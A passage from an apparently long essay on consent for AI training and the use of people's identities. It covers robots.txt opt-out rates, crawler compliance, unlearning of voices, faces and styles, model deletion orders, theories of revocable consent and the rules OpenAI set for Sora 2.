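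News publishers went furthest in blocking AI crawlers. By the end of 2023, 48 per cent of the most-used news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's. Most small businesses did nothing. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* looked at 569 startup websites and found that 467 named no AI crawler.

Lawenda's study is much larger and also records who wrote the signal. In October 2026 he collected robots.txt files, page tags and related files from 3,445,751 reachable sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. Between 0.70 per cent (Germany) and 3.82 per cent (Czech Republic) refused AI training in some form. Nearly all used robots.txt rules or Content Signals. TDMRep, the protocol designed for the European law, was the main signal for at most 1.73 per cent of the sites that opted out. Among sites that blocked crawlers by name, 20 to 42 per cent named one company's crawlers.

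These rates are probably too low. Lawenda took his lists of sites from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web that many AI developers train on. Its crawler obeys robots.txt, so sites that block it tend to be missing from the lists. To measure the gap, he drew 10,000 domains at random from Slovakia's official register. Of the reachable sites, 4.30 per cent opted out, compared with 2.94 per cent on the Common Crawl list. Even at the higher rate, more than 95 per cent of sites had no signal.

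As with account settings, leaving robots.txt open to AI crawlers doesn't mean a site's owner was willing to have its content used for training. Some owners may not know they can block the crawlers, and others have a reason not to. PPC Land cites a study by researchers at Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7 per cent of their weekly traffic within six weeks. An owner who fears the same loss may object to training and still not block the crawlers.

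### Delegated consent

Most site owners don't write their own robots.txt file; the company that hosts the site or supplies its software generates it. Lawenda matched files against these companies' templates and found that the default setting made a large difference.

| Company | Setting | Sites with the opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, Polish online shops | On unless the merchant changes it | 95.2% |
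| Shoptet, Czech, Slovak and Hungarian online shops | On unless the merchant changes it | 60.3% to 67.0% |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | Off until the customer switches it on | 0.32% to 2.09% |
| Squarespace, a website builder | Off until the customer switches it on | 0.19% |

The companies have different kinds of customers, so the table alone can't prove that the setting caused the difference. The history of Shoptet's files is better evidence. Lawenda checked archived copies from 25 shops and found that the line refusing training had appeared in 23 of them between mid-August and mid-September 2026. It is unlikely that 23 merchants each decided to add it within the same month. But he crawled the sites only weeks later, so his figures can't show how many merchants will eventually change the setting.

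Shoptet accounts for 78 per cent of Czech opt-outs. If its shops had no opt-out signal, the Czech rate would fall from 3.82 to 0.84 per cent, close to Germany's.

Lawenda calls this delegated consent, meaning a signal that a platform or another intermediary sets on behalf of its users. On paper, a Czech shopkeeper who has never heard of AI crawlers has refused them all, and a German baker whose website software writes no such line has left them free to crawl, though neither of them made that choice.

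The law is unsettled on whether the shopkeeper's refusal counts. The Directive requires the rightholder to make the reservation. In Kneschke's case, the Hamburg appeal court attributed the agency's reservation to the photographer because the agency held a licence under its contract with him. A shop platform usually has no licence to the shopkeeper's photographs, so that reasoning may not apply. But the platform writes the file on the shopkeeper's behalf, so a shopkeeper who finds the line and knowingly keeps it has arguably ratified it, though European courts would have to decide this under their own rules.

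Delegated consent is limited as a finding about people because Lawenda examined files and didn't interview owners. He can't tell a merchant who approves of the default from one who doesn't know it exists. He separated out "individual" files, which match no template, but 43 per cent of these also looked computer-generated, so fewer owners wrote their own refusal than his main figures suggest. The files also don't show blocking that a company does inside its network.

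A default that refuses copying is easier to correct than one that allows it, because an AI company may copy the pages before the owner notices the setting.

### Whether crawlers obey

Whether crawlers obey robots.txt depends on the crawler, and compliance has changed since 2024. For *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), researchers put up test websites and recorded what visiting crawlers did. Seven obeyed robots.txt, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and Common Crawl. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, fetched the file and ignored it. Smaller operators complied much less often. Of 23 crawlers used by third-party AI assistants, 20 never requested the file and only one fetched and obeyed it.

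The researchers also found that ChatGPT's built-in assistant obeyed robots.txt when it opened pages for users. Later, in December 2025, OpenAI removed from its documentation the promise that ChatGPT-User would comply, and it now states that robots.txt may not apply because a person started the request. Perplexity takes the same position, and Google says in its documentation that user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file. Anthropic says all three of its crawlers respect it.

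TollBit, a company that monitors bots and sells content licences, measured the effect in the first half of 2026. PPC Land reports that about 15 per cent of the AI page fetchers TollBit identified in Europe reached pages that the sites had closed to them. ChatGPT-User reached closed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named it in robots.txt. TollBit counts every request for a closed page as a bypass, whatever the bot operator's policy, and has a commercial interest in showing that robots.txt isn't enough. Still, the figures fit OpenAI's account of what ChatGPT-User does.

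OpenAI's argument has some merit, since nobody thinks a browser should check robots.txt before opening an article for a reader. But a browser shows her the article with its byline and advertisements, while a chatbot may give her a summary that leaves her no reason to visit the site. The exception also matters for identity. If a user asks a chatbot to edit a draft as a particular columnist would, the chatbot could consult her latest columns even though her site has closed them to training.

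Cloudflare has started to block crawlers instead of asking them to stay away. Since 15 September 2026, new sites on its network have by default blocked training crawlers and user-triggered crawlers on pages with ads. A crawler that hides its identity may still get through. The default is also an intermediary's decision and, for site owners who never look at it, another case of delegated consent.

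### Refusing after the copy

A site owner who learns late about AI training can still add a rule, but it applies only to later visits. To test what this means in practice, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, built 20 websites that gave each visiting crawler different details. One crawler might read that a woman named Alice came from New York, and another that she came from Los Angeles. If a chatbot later said she came from Los Angeles, the researchers knew which crawler had supplied the information.

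Eighteen chatbots answered questions about the sites. Ten repeated details that the sites gave only to the Google, Bing and Brave search crawlers, so blocking an AI company's own crawler wouldn't have kept the material out of its chatbot's answers. Some chatbots also used crawlers that presented themselves as ordinary web browsers.

The researchers then took ten sites offline and used robots.txt to disallow all crawlers on the other ten. They questioned the chatbots again one and two weeks later. Twelve of the 18 chatbots kept repeating material from both groups of sites, while Duck.ai stopped in both cases. This doesn't show that the twelve disobeyed robots.txt, since they or a search engine could have kept copies from before the change. The team used only 20 sites and didn't test any that had been closed from the start. The experiment does match the situation of someone who learns about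 a use after it has begun, which is when many people first think of refusing.

Image datasets create a longer delay. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) examined CommonPool in *How Do Data Owners Say No?* CommonPool is a public collection of 12.8 billion image links and captions that researchers took from Common Crawl, and people had downloaded it more than two million times by July 2025. Because it contains no pictures, anyone who wants to train on it runs a program that fetches each image from its original address.

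Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, yet Lee and colleagues found that the dataset links to many images on sites that now name its crawler in the file, usually to block it completely. They suspect that the owners added the rule after Common Crawl had archived their pages. The links stayed in the dataset, and the program that fetches the images doesn't identify itself as an AI crawler by default. A site can therefore ban GPTBot, Bytespider and Common Crawl by name and still supply images to anyone who uses the links.

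Owners had also refused in other ways that the collection process missed. Lee and colleagues read the terms of service of the 50 web domains that supplied the most images in an English-language sample, and found that 60 per cent of the images came from domains whose terms prohibit scraping. They estimate that about 122 million images in the full collection carry a copyright notice and that 9 to 13 per cent have a watermark. A notice isn't always a refusal of AI training, and many of the domains are storage services whose terms may not reflect the wishes of whoever ran the site that displayed the picture. This is hard to check because the dataset leaves out that site's address. Lee and colleagues want future datasets to include it, and they argue for moving to opt-in because many owners don't understand scraping or training well enough for an opt-out to mean much.

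### Names, voices and faces on other people's sites

Szpunar writes that intellectual property law "can only address a small fraction" of AI's consequences. The law's limits are clear when somebody wants to protect her identity.

The owner of a site controls its robots.txt. A columnist can close her personal page to AI crawlers, but her newspaper decides whether to close the site that holds twenty years of her columns, and it may prefer to license them. Appearing in a stock photograph gives a person no copyright in it. Under EU copyright law, the right to opt the picture out of text and data mining belongs to whoever holds the rights, normally the photographer or an agency. A narrator may have rights in her recorded performance, but she has often transferred them to the publisher. All of these people may have other legal claims, such as an objection under European data protection law, but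 they don't control robots.txt on sites that others own.

The signals also apply to a web address, while copies of a person's face and voice can be anywhere. Suppose an actor and her agency both block AI crawlers from their sites. A fan page may still have her portrait, and a company could clone her voice from an hour of her talking on a podcast or a local paper's video of her opening a shop. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* mentions standards such as C2PA and IPTC PLUS, which can attach an opt-out to the image file itself, so that copies could carry it too. At present few images carry even basic ownership information. Lee and colleagues found a completed copyright field in only about 2.3 per cent of the files they checked, and a photographer who fills in that field is not giving or refusing consent for the person pictured.

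Names are even harder to protect with these signals, because other people publish them too. No signal on Angwin's own site could stop a crawler from collecting her name and career details from a review of her book, and if the free-expression argument for factual reference is right, none should. Her complaint is about the invented advice, which none of these signals addresses. A site owner can use Content Signals to refuse search, AI answers or training, but not imitation of a named person. If, as Superhuman says, its tool ran on other firms' models, it could have obeyed every robots.txt file and still launched Expert Review.

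These signals could be most useful for protecting a writer's style, at least when the writer's work appears on few sites. A model learns a style from many examples, so it has less to learn from if a novelist's publisher reserves its rights and keeps the full text off the open web. This works only for books that AI companies haven't already copied, and only if those companies avoid pirate libraries.

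## Withdrawing consent from a model that keeps training

People who agree to an AI use and then change their minds have a problem similar to that of a website owner who adds a do-not-train rule but can't recall pages a crawler has already copied. Suppose an audiobook narrator licenses her voice to a speech company in January. The company records her for 20 hours, trains a model on her recordings and those of thousands of other speakers, and sells her voice under her name. It also publishes the model for anyone to download, and trains a smaller, cheaper model on speech that the first one generated. In October she hears her voice in an advertisement for a loan company and tells the speech company to stop.

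| Where her voice is | What removal means | What it costs | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored recordings | Deleting the files, the clips cut from them and the backups | Little, if the company kept track of the clips | Copies nobody can find |
| The next training run | Leaving her recordings out | Almost nothing | Recordings of her that other people uploaded |
| The trained model | Training it again without her, or adjusting its weights (the numbers it learned in training) | From hours of computing to the price of a new model | Often the ability to imitate her |
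| The smaller model | Finding the generated clips in her voice, then training again | The same, plus the search | Everything, if nobody labelled the clips |
| Downloaded copies | Persuading each holder to delete theirs | No technical means exists | Nearly everything |
| The product | Taking her off the menu and refusing requests to imitate her | About a day for the menu | Audio that customers have already exported |

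In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) use the term "temporality problem" for the fact that a person can agree in a moment but can't withdraw as quickly, because their data leaves traces in the weights, developers go on adapting the model, and its output becomes training material for other models. Both work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. They call the weakening link between what a person agreed to and what the systems now do "consent decay". In one of their examples, an actor allows their voice to be used for audiobooks, and the synthetic voice could then give financial advice or endorse a politician.

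### Training again without her

The cheapest remedy is to delete the narrator's recordings before the next training run. A company that regularly releases new versions could remove her from its latest model within one cycle if it knows where her recordings went. Engineers cut audio into clips and merge it with other collections, and Pistilli and Trevelin note that this preparation often obscures where data came from. A firm that adapts another company's model may never have had the original data.

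Until then the old model stays in use. Removing her from it completely means retraining it from scratch without her recordings. In *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025) put the time needed to retrain Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator released in 2022, at roughly 150,000 hours on one graphics processor. At an assumed $2 an hour, honouring one request this way would cost $300,000.

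In 2024 the French data protection authority, CNIL, recommended that developers collect requests and retrain periodically. Pistilli and Trevelin say the advice applies to developers who still have their training data, and only if the effort isn't disproportionate. Ideally, developers would retrain within the GDPR's deadline of a few months for answering requests. Four runs a year would take 600,000 processor-hours even for this fairly small model. Pistilli and Trevelin doubt that this is realistic, especially for open models with no business behind them.

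The cost of retraining is a good reason not to do it immediately, but the company was going to train the next version anyway, so cost is a poor reason to leave the narrator in it. The company could give her a date by which it will release a model without her and retire the old one.

Developers can also prepare for withdrawals before training. Under a scheme called SISA, a developer splits the training data into, say, 100 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. When somebody withdraws consent, the developer retrains only the model that was trained on her data, which takes about a hundredth of the computation needed to retrain all of them. But each model has learned from only 1 per cent of the data, which is a serious handicap for generative models because they depend on large amounts of it.

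### Teaching a model not to copy a voice

For voices, even full retraining may achieve very little, because current speech programs can copy a voice that was not in their training data from a sample of about three seconds. In *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a speech model on 50,000 hours of English audio and chose ten speakers to remove. They scored how closely the model copied each speaker, on a scale where recordings of two different people get about 0.17. The original model scored 0.708 for the ten speakers. A new model trained without their recordings still scored 0.687, because it had learned from the other speakers how to copy a voice.

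The researchers then tried unlearning, which changes a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Their best method teaches the model to read the text in a random voice when it is given a sample of a removed speaker. The random voices come from the original model, which generates a new one whenever it gets text without a sample. A fixed change to the speaker's voice would be less safe because somebody could reverse it, for example by lowering a pitch that the model had raised.

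The voice-similarity score for the ten removed speakers fell to 0.169, about the level for two strangers, while the score for other speakers dropped only from 0.649 to 0.631. A cruder method also reached a low score, but mostly by turning the removed speakers' speech into noise. The better method also worked for a speaker who was never in the training data.

Although the researchers call this unlearning, it adds to the model a trained refusal to copy particular people. This training requires recordings of those people. The researchers had an average of about 20 minutes of audio for each of the ten speakers, kept five minutes for testing and trained on the rest. The narrator would have to let the company use her recordings once more to stop the model from imitating her.

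The result may not carry over to other models. In *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, Lee, Shin and Lee (2026) applied the same method to a different speech program, F5-TTS. After 430 hours of training on two graphics processors, the score for ten removed speakers had fallen only from 0.657 to 0.510. They were comparing it with their own method, and scores from two programs aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large.

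Their own method, TruS, needs no training and blocks the voice while the model is generating speech. If a user supplies a sample of someone who has opted out, TruS compares the model's internal activity with its average activity for 30 other speakers, and subtracts part of what is distinctive about that person. The score from speaker-recognition software fell to 0.477 for people in the training data. For people the model had never heard, it fell by just over a quarter, from 0.668 to 0.488. These scores don't show whether a human listener would still recognise the narrator.

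Blocking at output is quick and leaves other speakers' voices unchanged. But the company has to keep a voice sample from everyone who has opted out, so it holds biometric data on the people who least wanted to be in its system. Blocking one person's voice could also stop someone with a similar voice from using the program, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

### Faces that come back

Developers of image models have more experience with removal, and their results are discouraging because models usually change again afterwards. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) used seven methods to erase 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then trained each altered model further on pictures of other celebrities, as a developer might when updating a product. Before and after this training, they asked for portraits of the erased people and checked the pictures with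 a face-recognition program.

| Removal method | Erased celebrity recognised before further training | After |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 69.3% |
| SHS | 7.5% | 89.3% |
| SalUn | 36.3% | 93.9% |
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% |
| SDD | 55.6% | 96.5% |

None of the new training pictures showed the erased celebrities, so the model could not have relearned their faces from them. It must have kept enough information about the faces for unrelated training to bring them back. A developer who used EraseDiff and tested the model on the day of the removal would have found no trace of the celebrities.

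UCE held up well, so erased content doesn't always return. But *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) cites later work by George and colleagues, who revived erased content under every erasure method they examined. They trained on material that started close to the erased subject and gradually moved away from it, which is a harder test than a routine update.

Withdrawals also arrive one at a time. Lee, Mai and colleagues removed 12 artistic styles from an image model in sequence. The first removal went well, but after a few more the model began to lose other styles and objects, and after the twelfth it no longer produced meaningful pictures. Each removal had moved the weights further from their trained values. Removing all the requested styles together from the original model did much less damage, but a company would have to redo the whole removal for every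 new request. Lee, Mai and colleagues reduced the damage by limiting how far each removal could change the weights.

### Blocking the name and leaving the style

The simplest block rejects any prompt that contains a person's name. It can stop false attribution, such as advice "from" a columnist, but the model can still write like her. *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (2026) notes that users can get round such filters by rewording the request. Someone who wants a particular painter's style can describe the brushwork, palette and usual subjects instead of naming the painter.

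Removal inside the model can have the same weakness. *Unlearn in Context* (2026) warns that a removal trained on one fixed keyword may apply only to that keyword, so it trains on varied prompts, such as "a photo of Henry Cavill smiling". Style is even harder to remove because it isn't confined to one part of the picture. *Obliviate* (2026) compared methods for erasing Van Gogh's style from several image generators, and some left his swirling skies noticeable.

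*Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (2025) found that adding an artist's name to a prompt often made little or no difference to the style of pictures from two newer generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev. An artist who tests such a model by typing her name might conclude that it can't imitate her style, but the model may be able to do so without associating that style with her name.

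Style removal also affects people who never asked for it. Lee, Mai and colleagues erased Abstractionism from a model and found that it lost more of its ability to produce styles closer to Abstractionism. If a painter withdraws, the model may also lose the styles of similar artists, including some who have licensed their work to the company and expect to be paid. The case for removal from the weights is therefore weakest for style, which the law seldom protects anyway.

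### Downloaded copies and later models

The narrator's company can take its model off the download page, but it can't delete the copies people already have. Someone with a copy may never learn that she has withdrawn consent, and may go on training it for other purposes. If the company had weakened the model's ability to imitate her before publishing it, that training could restore the ability, as ordinary updates did with the celebrities' faces.

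Holders also compress models to run them on cheaper machines, usually by rounding each weight to one of a few permitted values. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) explains why this can undo unlearning in a language model. In a version of Meta's Llama with 8 billion weights, even a large removal changes each weight by about one millionth, while the permitted values are more than 800 times that far apart. Most weights therefore round to the same value as before the removal. In a 2025 experiment that the paper cites, compression restored up to 83 per cent of the removed knowledge.

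*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that compression did much less to restore private details such as social insurance numbers, but that this doesn't guarantee they are gone. Nobody can work out one person's number from another's. But a model has many other sources from which to reconstruct a well-known columnist's style and opinions, including reviews, quotations and imitators.

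Publishing a cleaned model can also expose the people who asked to be removed. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) shows that the changes in a model's weights reveal which artists' styles its developer erased. Its method identified the styles correctly in nearly every test, including some in which the developer had erased 20 at once. Anyone with access to the changes could compile a list of the artists who asked for removal.

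The narrator's voice also survives in the smaller model, which learned from generated clips of speech. She never recorded those clips, so deleting her recordings doesn't remove them. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* that after two or three generations nobody can trace whose work made the synthetic data possible. The company could prevent this by labelling each clip at generation with the voice it imitates. Labelling the clips years later would be much harder.

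### Orders to delete a model

Regulators can impose a stricter remedy by making a company delete the model itself. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, settled with Everalbum, the maker of the photo-storage app Ever. The company had switched on face recognition by default for most users and used their photos to develop its own face-recognition technology. It had also kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, after promising to delete them. The settlement required it to delete those photos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from users' photos. The FTC obtained similar terms from the weight-loss company WW in 2022, over an app that collected children's data without their parents' permission, and from the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023, over face recognition in its shops.

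Deleting the model works even if no unlearning method does. It also removes much of the reward for launching before asking for consent, because a company that can keep its model after paying a fine or apologising has still gained from not asking. Someone negotiating with that company after launch is in a weaker position if both sides know that the company will keep the model whatever she answers.

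Deleting the model is also a blunt remedy, because it takes the model away from customers who relied on it and contributors who agreed to it. The FTC acted against companies it accused of deceptive or unfair conduct, and a narrator who consented freely in January and changed her mind in October cannot make that accusation about the training. Deletion suits a product that a company built on voices it never had permission to use. When one person withdraws from a lawful product, removing her voice from sale and leaving it out of the next version is more proportionate. Neither remedy recovers copies that strangers have downloaded.

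### Whether consent must stay revocable

Withdrawal matters only if the narrator is entitled to it. She signed a contract and took the fee, and might reasonably be held to it. In everyday life, though, people can withdraw their consent, and Dougherty (2013), in *Fickle consent*, asks why. In one of his examples, his friend Alfred arranges to have his ear pierced but loses his nerve that morning. Dougherty knows that Alfred always regrets backing out, but it would still be wrong to pierce his ear. In another, Bethany lets Dougherty take a short cut across her lawn, then withdraws permission because she wrongly suspects him of stealing her garden gnome. It would be wrong for him to keep crossing it.

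Respect for autonomy doesn't explain this, in Dougherty's view, because Alfred's earlier decision was his own too. Promises bind people to their past decisions, and consent could have worked the same way. He argues instead that a rule favouring the present refusal serves people better than one that makes the first yes final. People learn more and their values mature, so they need room to correct mistakes. The rule is also easier to follow, because anyone can ask a person what she wants now, whereas memories of what she agreed to last month may conflict. He gives the example of a man who claims that a woman's drunken invitation earlier in the evening was unconditional.

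Dougherty makes an exception for binding contracts. A landlord can't evict a tenant on a whim, because the tenant relies heavily on the lease and the landlord loses fairly little by keeping to it. He thinks people need more flexibility in contracts about their own persons, and gives indentured servitude as an example of a contract to oppose.

Sun goes further, arguing that consent to what others do to one's body must always be revocable, whatever the person intended when she gave it. One of her arguments is that people may lack information about their future selves. You might know everything about a dress but still not know enough to promise to wear it, unaltered, to a gala in a year, because your body or taste may change. On this view, the original consent is valid until you revoke it.

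Sun's main argument is about bodily integrity, which she describes as the point where a person's experience meets the rest of the world. In her view, someone who experiences her body as under threat has a claim to make the threat stop, even if fear has clouded her judgement. So Sun and Dougherty disagree about a patient who chooses surgery without anaesthetic and begs the surgeon to stop halfway through. Dougherty thinks it plausible that the surgeon may carry on, because pain has distorted the patient's refusal, while Sun calls carrying on a violation.

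For property, she mentions gifts as a case where irrevocable consent seems unproblematic. If you give away a coat, you can't demand it back.

Sun doesn't discuss voices or faces, which fit neither side neatly. A voice comes from a person's body and listeners identify her by it, but a clone of it can read out a loan advertisement while she is asleep and feels nothing. Sun's main argument depends on what a person experiences through her body, so it doesn't directly apply to this case. It comes closer to applying to synthetic sexual images, which many victims experience as an assault on themselves even though nobody touched them.

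A cloned voice is also quite unlike a coat, because nobody blames you for what someone does in a coat you gave them. The narrator's friends may think she endorses the loan company, and another customer could have her say something worse tomorrow. She still needs her voice, so she can't complete the transfer and goes on living with its consequences. Sun's point about the dress therefore applies to her quite well, because she can't know in January what she will be willing to seem to say ten years later.

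Dougherty's test for contracts helps to settle where the right to withdraw should end. A publisher that has finished an audiobook in the narrator's cloned voice has relied on her permission, and she loses little if it stays on sale. A right to recall it would make her risky to hire. But the company can generate future audio in another voice, and each new clip in hers may attribute to her something she would have refused to say. It therefore makes sense to let her stop new output after a short notice period, while holding her to her consent for works that others have already completed. The same should apply to names, because every new comment under a columnist's byline is a new attribution. Audiences don't attribute work in a writer's style to her by name, so a fixed-term licence without early withdrawal seems fair for style.

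Some performers may prefer to sell irrevocable rights, since a buyer will pay more for certainty. Dougherty recognises that binding oneself can be valuable, and points out that people can do it through promises with penalties while keeping their consent revocable. A narrator could similarly agree to repay part of her fee if she withdraws early. A fixed term could give an investor most of the certainty they need.

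Someone who agrees only after launch can withdraw permission only for output, because the training is already over. A company that tells her she can "withdraw at any time" without explaining this limit is making a promise it can't keep.

### What continuing consent needs

If output is the part a person can still control, a company that wants her consent to remain meaningful has to tell her about each new kind of use before it begins and ask again. The narrator agreed to audiobooks, so the company would need her consent again for advertising, a chatbot that speaks in her voice, or a version in a language she doesn't know. It wouldn't need to ask about a faster server or a corrected pronunciation. This limit matters because people who get constant requests stop reading them, an effect Pistilli and Trevelin call consent fatigue. A useful test is whether the change might reasonably alter her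 answer.

Consent should also expire. Pistilli and Trevelin cite a 2016 article by the legal scholar Bart Custers on expiry dates for consent. Two or three years might suit a voice product, because speech programs can change a lot in that time. If the narrator doesn't answer a renewal request, the company should stop, because she may have moved, fallen ill or died. Renewal also lets her ask for a better price once she knows how much people use her voice.

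A person who consents to a model's use of her identity needs a workable way to withdraw. Before she signs, the company should tell her what it can remove, by when, and what it can't remove. It could take her off the menu in a day and out of the next model by a stated date, and admit that it can't remove downloaded copies. If it keeps using a model that learned from her, it might continue paying her a reduced fee until it retires that model, which would give it a reason not to delay. She should keep any payments she has already earned. Some performers' union contracts already provide part of this by letting them suspend consent during a strike.

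Withdrawing consent only works if there is a record of which recordings went into which model, which clips the company generated in the narrator's voice, and for whom. The company needs the record to find her data and to keep synthetic clips out of later training. She needs it so that she can learn about the loan advertisement from a report instead of hearing it on the radio. An outside auditor should be able to check the record, because she can't inspect the model's weights herself, and a model that refuses to imitate her today may imitate her after the next update.

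Like opt-in, these conditions are realistic for a company that sells particular people's voices, faces or names, but hardly realistic for one that trains on millions of strangers' recordings. Small firms might find the record-keeping burdensome, though a company that bills customers by the minute of speech already tracks those minutes.

### Asking permission for each request

Hutiri and colleagues propose building much of this into the product. They work at Sony AI, part of a group that also owns one of the largest record companies and would benefit from new licensing income. They argue that a yes or no to training gives people too little control, since it can't specify who may use the result, for what, or for how long. They would check permission at inference, each time a user makes a request.

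In their worked example, a user asks for a song made from "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the musician Grimes. One program picks out the song and the singer. A second looks them up in a consent registry, where rights holders record what they allow. Grimes's entry, based on terms she set in a real pilot scheme, lets people combine her voice with their own material but not with somebody else's song. The song has no entry, which counts as a refusal. The system declines and suggests an acceptable request.

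The registry meets several of the conditions for continuing consent. A rights holder can limit her permission by purpose or date and revoke it, and the next request reflects the change without retraining. She can ask for reports on who has looked her up, and the log of outputs provides a basis for payment. The narrator could have ruled out financial advertising on the first day. If Grammarly had used such a registry, Expert Review would have found no entry for Julia Angwin and shown no comment under her name.

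The registry check does not cover training. After the narrator withdraws from the registry, the weights still reflect her recordings and the model can imitate her as well as before. She is therefore protected only when requests pass through the registry, and anyone running a downloaded copy can skip it. Hutiri and colleagues would still ask for separate consent to training, but they concede that this choice is made once and for all and depends on trusting the developer.

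The system also has to recognise whom a request concerns, which is easy when the request includes a name. But the proposal treats material that users supply, such as a song or a photo, as original, with permission implied. A user could therefore upload a minute of the narrator's audiobook, present it as his own recording and ask the program to continue in that voice. To detect this, the company would have to compare every upload with stored samples of protected voices, so it would again need the biometric file that TruS requires.

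Requests that name nobody pose a different problem. A user who asks for "a warm, slightly hoarse woman in her fifties" might get a voice close to the narrator's, and there is no entry to consult. Hutiri and colleagues suggest steering such users towards artists who have agreed, but admit that this may mostly benefit artists who are already famous, and that nobody can consent on behalf of a whole genre.

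A rule that there is no permission unless a registry records it would block too much if a company applied it to every factual mention of a person. The registry would need to cover only imitation and attribution, and a program will sometimes have trouble telling parody from impersonation.

Hutiri and colleagues list other unsolved problems: what to do when a singer agrees but a songwriter refuses, who should own the database, and how it would work across countries with different laws. They describe a design and an example but no working system, and they accept that nobody has established how accurately software could check such conditions. They also recognise that many artists oppose AI in creative work whatever the terms. A singer who never registers would keep her name and voice out of the permitted output, but a model that had learned from her songs could still produce cheap music that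 competes with them.

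## When companies ask after launch: reversals, licences and settlements

OpenAI came close to asking permission for each request in Sora 2, a video generator released on 30 September 2025 with an app for sharing clips. People who joined the app recorded their faces and voices, then chose which other users could put them in videos. This system covered only living people. OpenAI had looser rules for fictional characters and the dead, and changed both sets of rules within weeks.

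### Sora 2's three rules

OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) describes how living people who had signed up could revoke access to their likeness at any time and could see and delete any video that included them, even other users' unpublished drafts. OpenAI also took measures to block depictions of public figures who hadn't signed up.

*OpenAI's Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* (Jackson, 2025) reports the reverse arrangement for copyrighted characters, which Sora could generate unless the owner opted out. OpenAI would not accept one opt-out for a studio's whole catalogue, so owners had to report each violation they found. OpenAI asked nobody for permission to depict the dead. WYSU's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025) mentions fake footage of Princess Diana, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X, and clips of Martin Luther King stealing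 from a grocery store.

Three days after the launch, Altman's *Sora update #1* promised the owners of characters more control, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness", and a share of the revenue. The head of the Motion Picture Association, the studios' trade body, replied that OpenAI, not the owners, was responsible for preventing infringement. SAG-AFTRA's leaders told members that "Opt-out isn't consent", as TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's Sean Astin Condemns Sora 2's 'Opt-Out' Copyright Model* reports, though they praised the system for living people.

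| | Fictional characters | Living people | The dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom OpenAI asked before use | Nobody, though it told studios and agencies how to opt out | Each person | Nobody |
| What refusal achieved | At first, action on the violations an owner reported; later, a promised choice that included no use at all | No use, in principle | A block on videos of King, after his estate complained |
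| Payment | A promised share of revenue | Not part of the rules | Not part of the rules |
| Clips already made | Removal on request | The person could delete those in the app | Many had already spread to other platforms |

The rule for living people was opt-in from the first day, but it did not protect all of them. TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* reports that Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, told SAG-AFTRA that users were generating videos of him without his permission. In a joint statement reprinted in Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025), OpenAI "expressed regret" and said it had strengthened its safeguards. A video generator can keep an opt-in promise only if its filters recognise everyone who hasn't opted in. Cranston had a union and talent agencies that could take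 up his complaint, while an unknown actor would have had to find the clips and report them.

OpenAI cited "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures but accepted that estates should have the final say. King's estate got depictions of him blocked about three weeks after the launch. Robin Williams's daughter Zelda asked the public to stop sending her videos of her father. An estate can protect a dead person's reputation and income, and California gives heirs that right for 70 years, but its approval is a guess about what that person would have wanted. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article in the University of Miami's law review, notes that OpenAI kept allowing depictions of dead celebrities after it tightened the rules for living ones. Some of that freedom is worth protecting, since a film-maker shouldn't need a family's approval to portray a politician, but a fake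 clip of King shoplifting is a poor reason to protect it.

OpenAI relaxed its rule for living people in March 2026. Under OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users could make videos from photographs of family and friends after attesting that the people pictured had consented. OpenAI no longer asked those people for consent itself, though it set stricter limits on these videos than on others.

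The largest licence also came after the launch. In December 2025 Disney agreed to let Sora users generate more than 200 of its characters for three years. The deal covered only animated, masked and creature characters, and excluded performers' likenesses and voices. A user could therefore have generated Darth Vader's mask but not James Earl Jones's voice. That is the right place for the line, since Disney owns the character and Jones's family controls his voice. Disney also planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) describes the arrangement as entirely in stock warrants (rights to buy shares), with no cash licence fee.

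OpenAI dropped Sora on 24 March 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI drops AI video tool Sora, startling Disney, sources say* (2026) reports that the Disney deal never closed and no money changed hands. The app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI scheduled the end of developers' access for 24 September. In *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, OpenAI promises to delete users' data permanently after any last chance to export it. That covers the recordings people made of themselves, but not clips that had already left the app. Field's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* (2026) reports complaints from civil society groups that the closure offered no redress for those clips.

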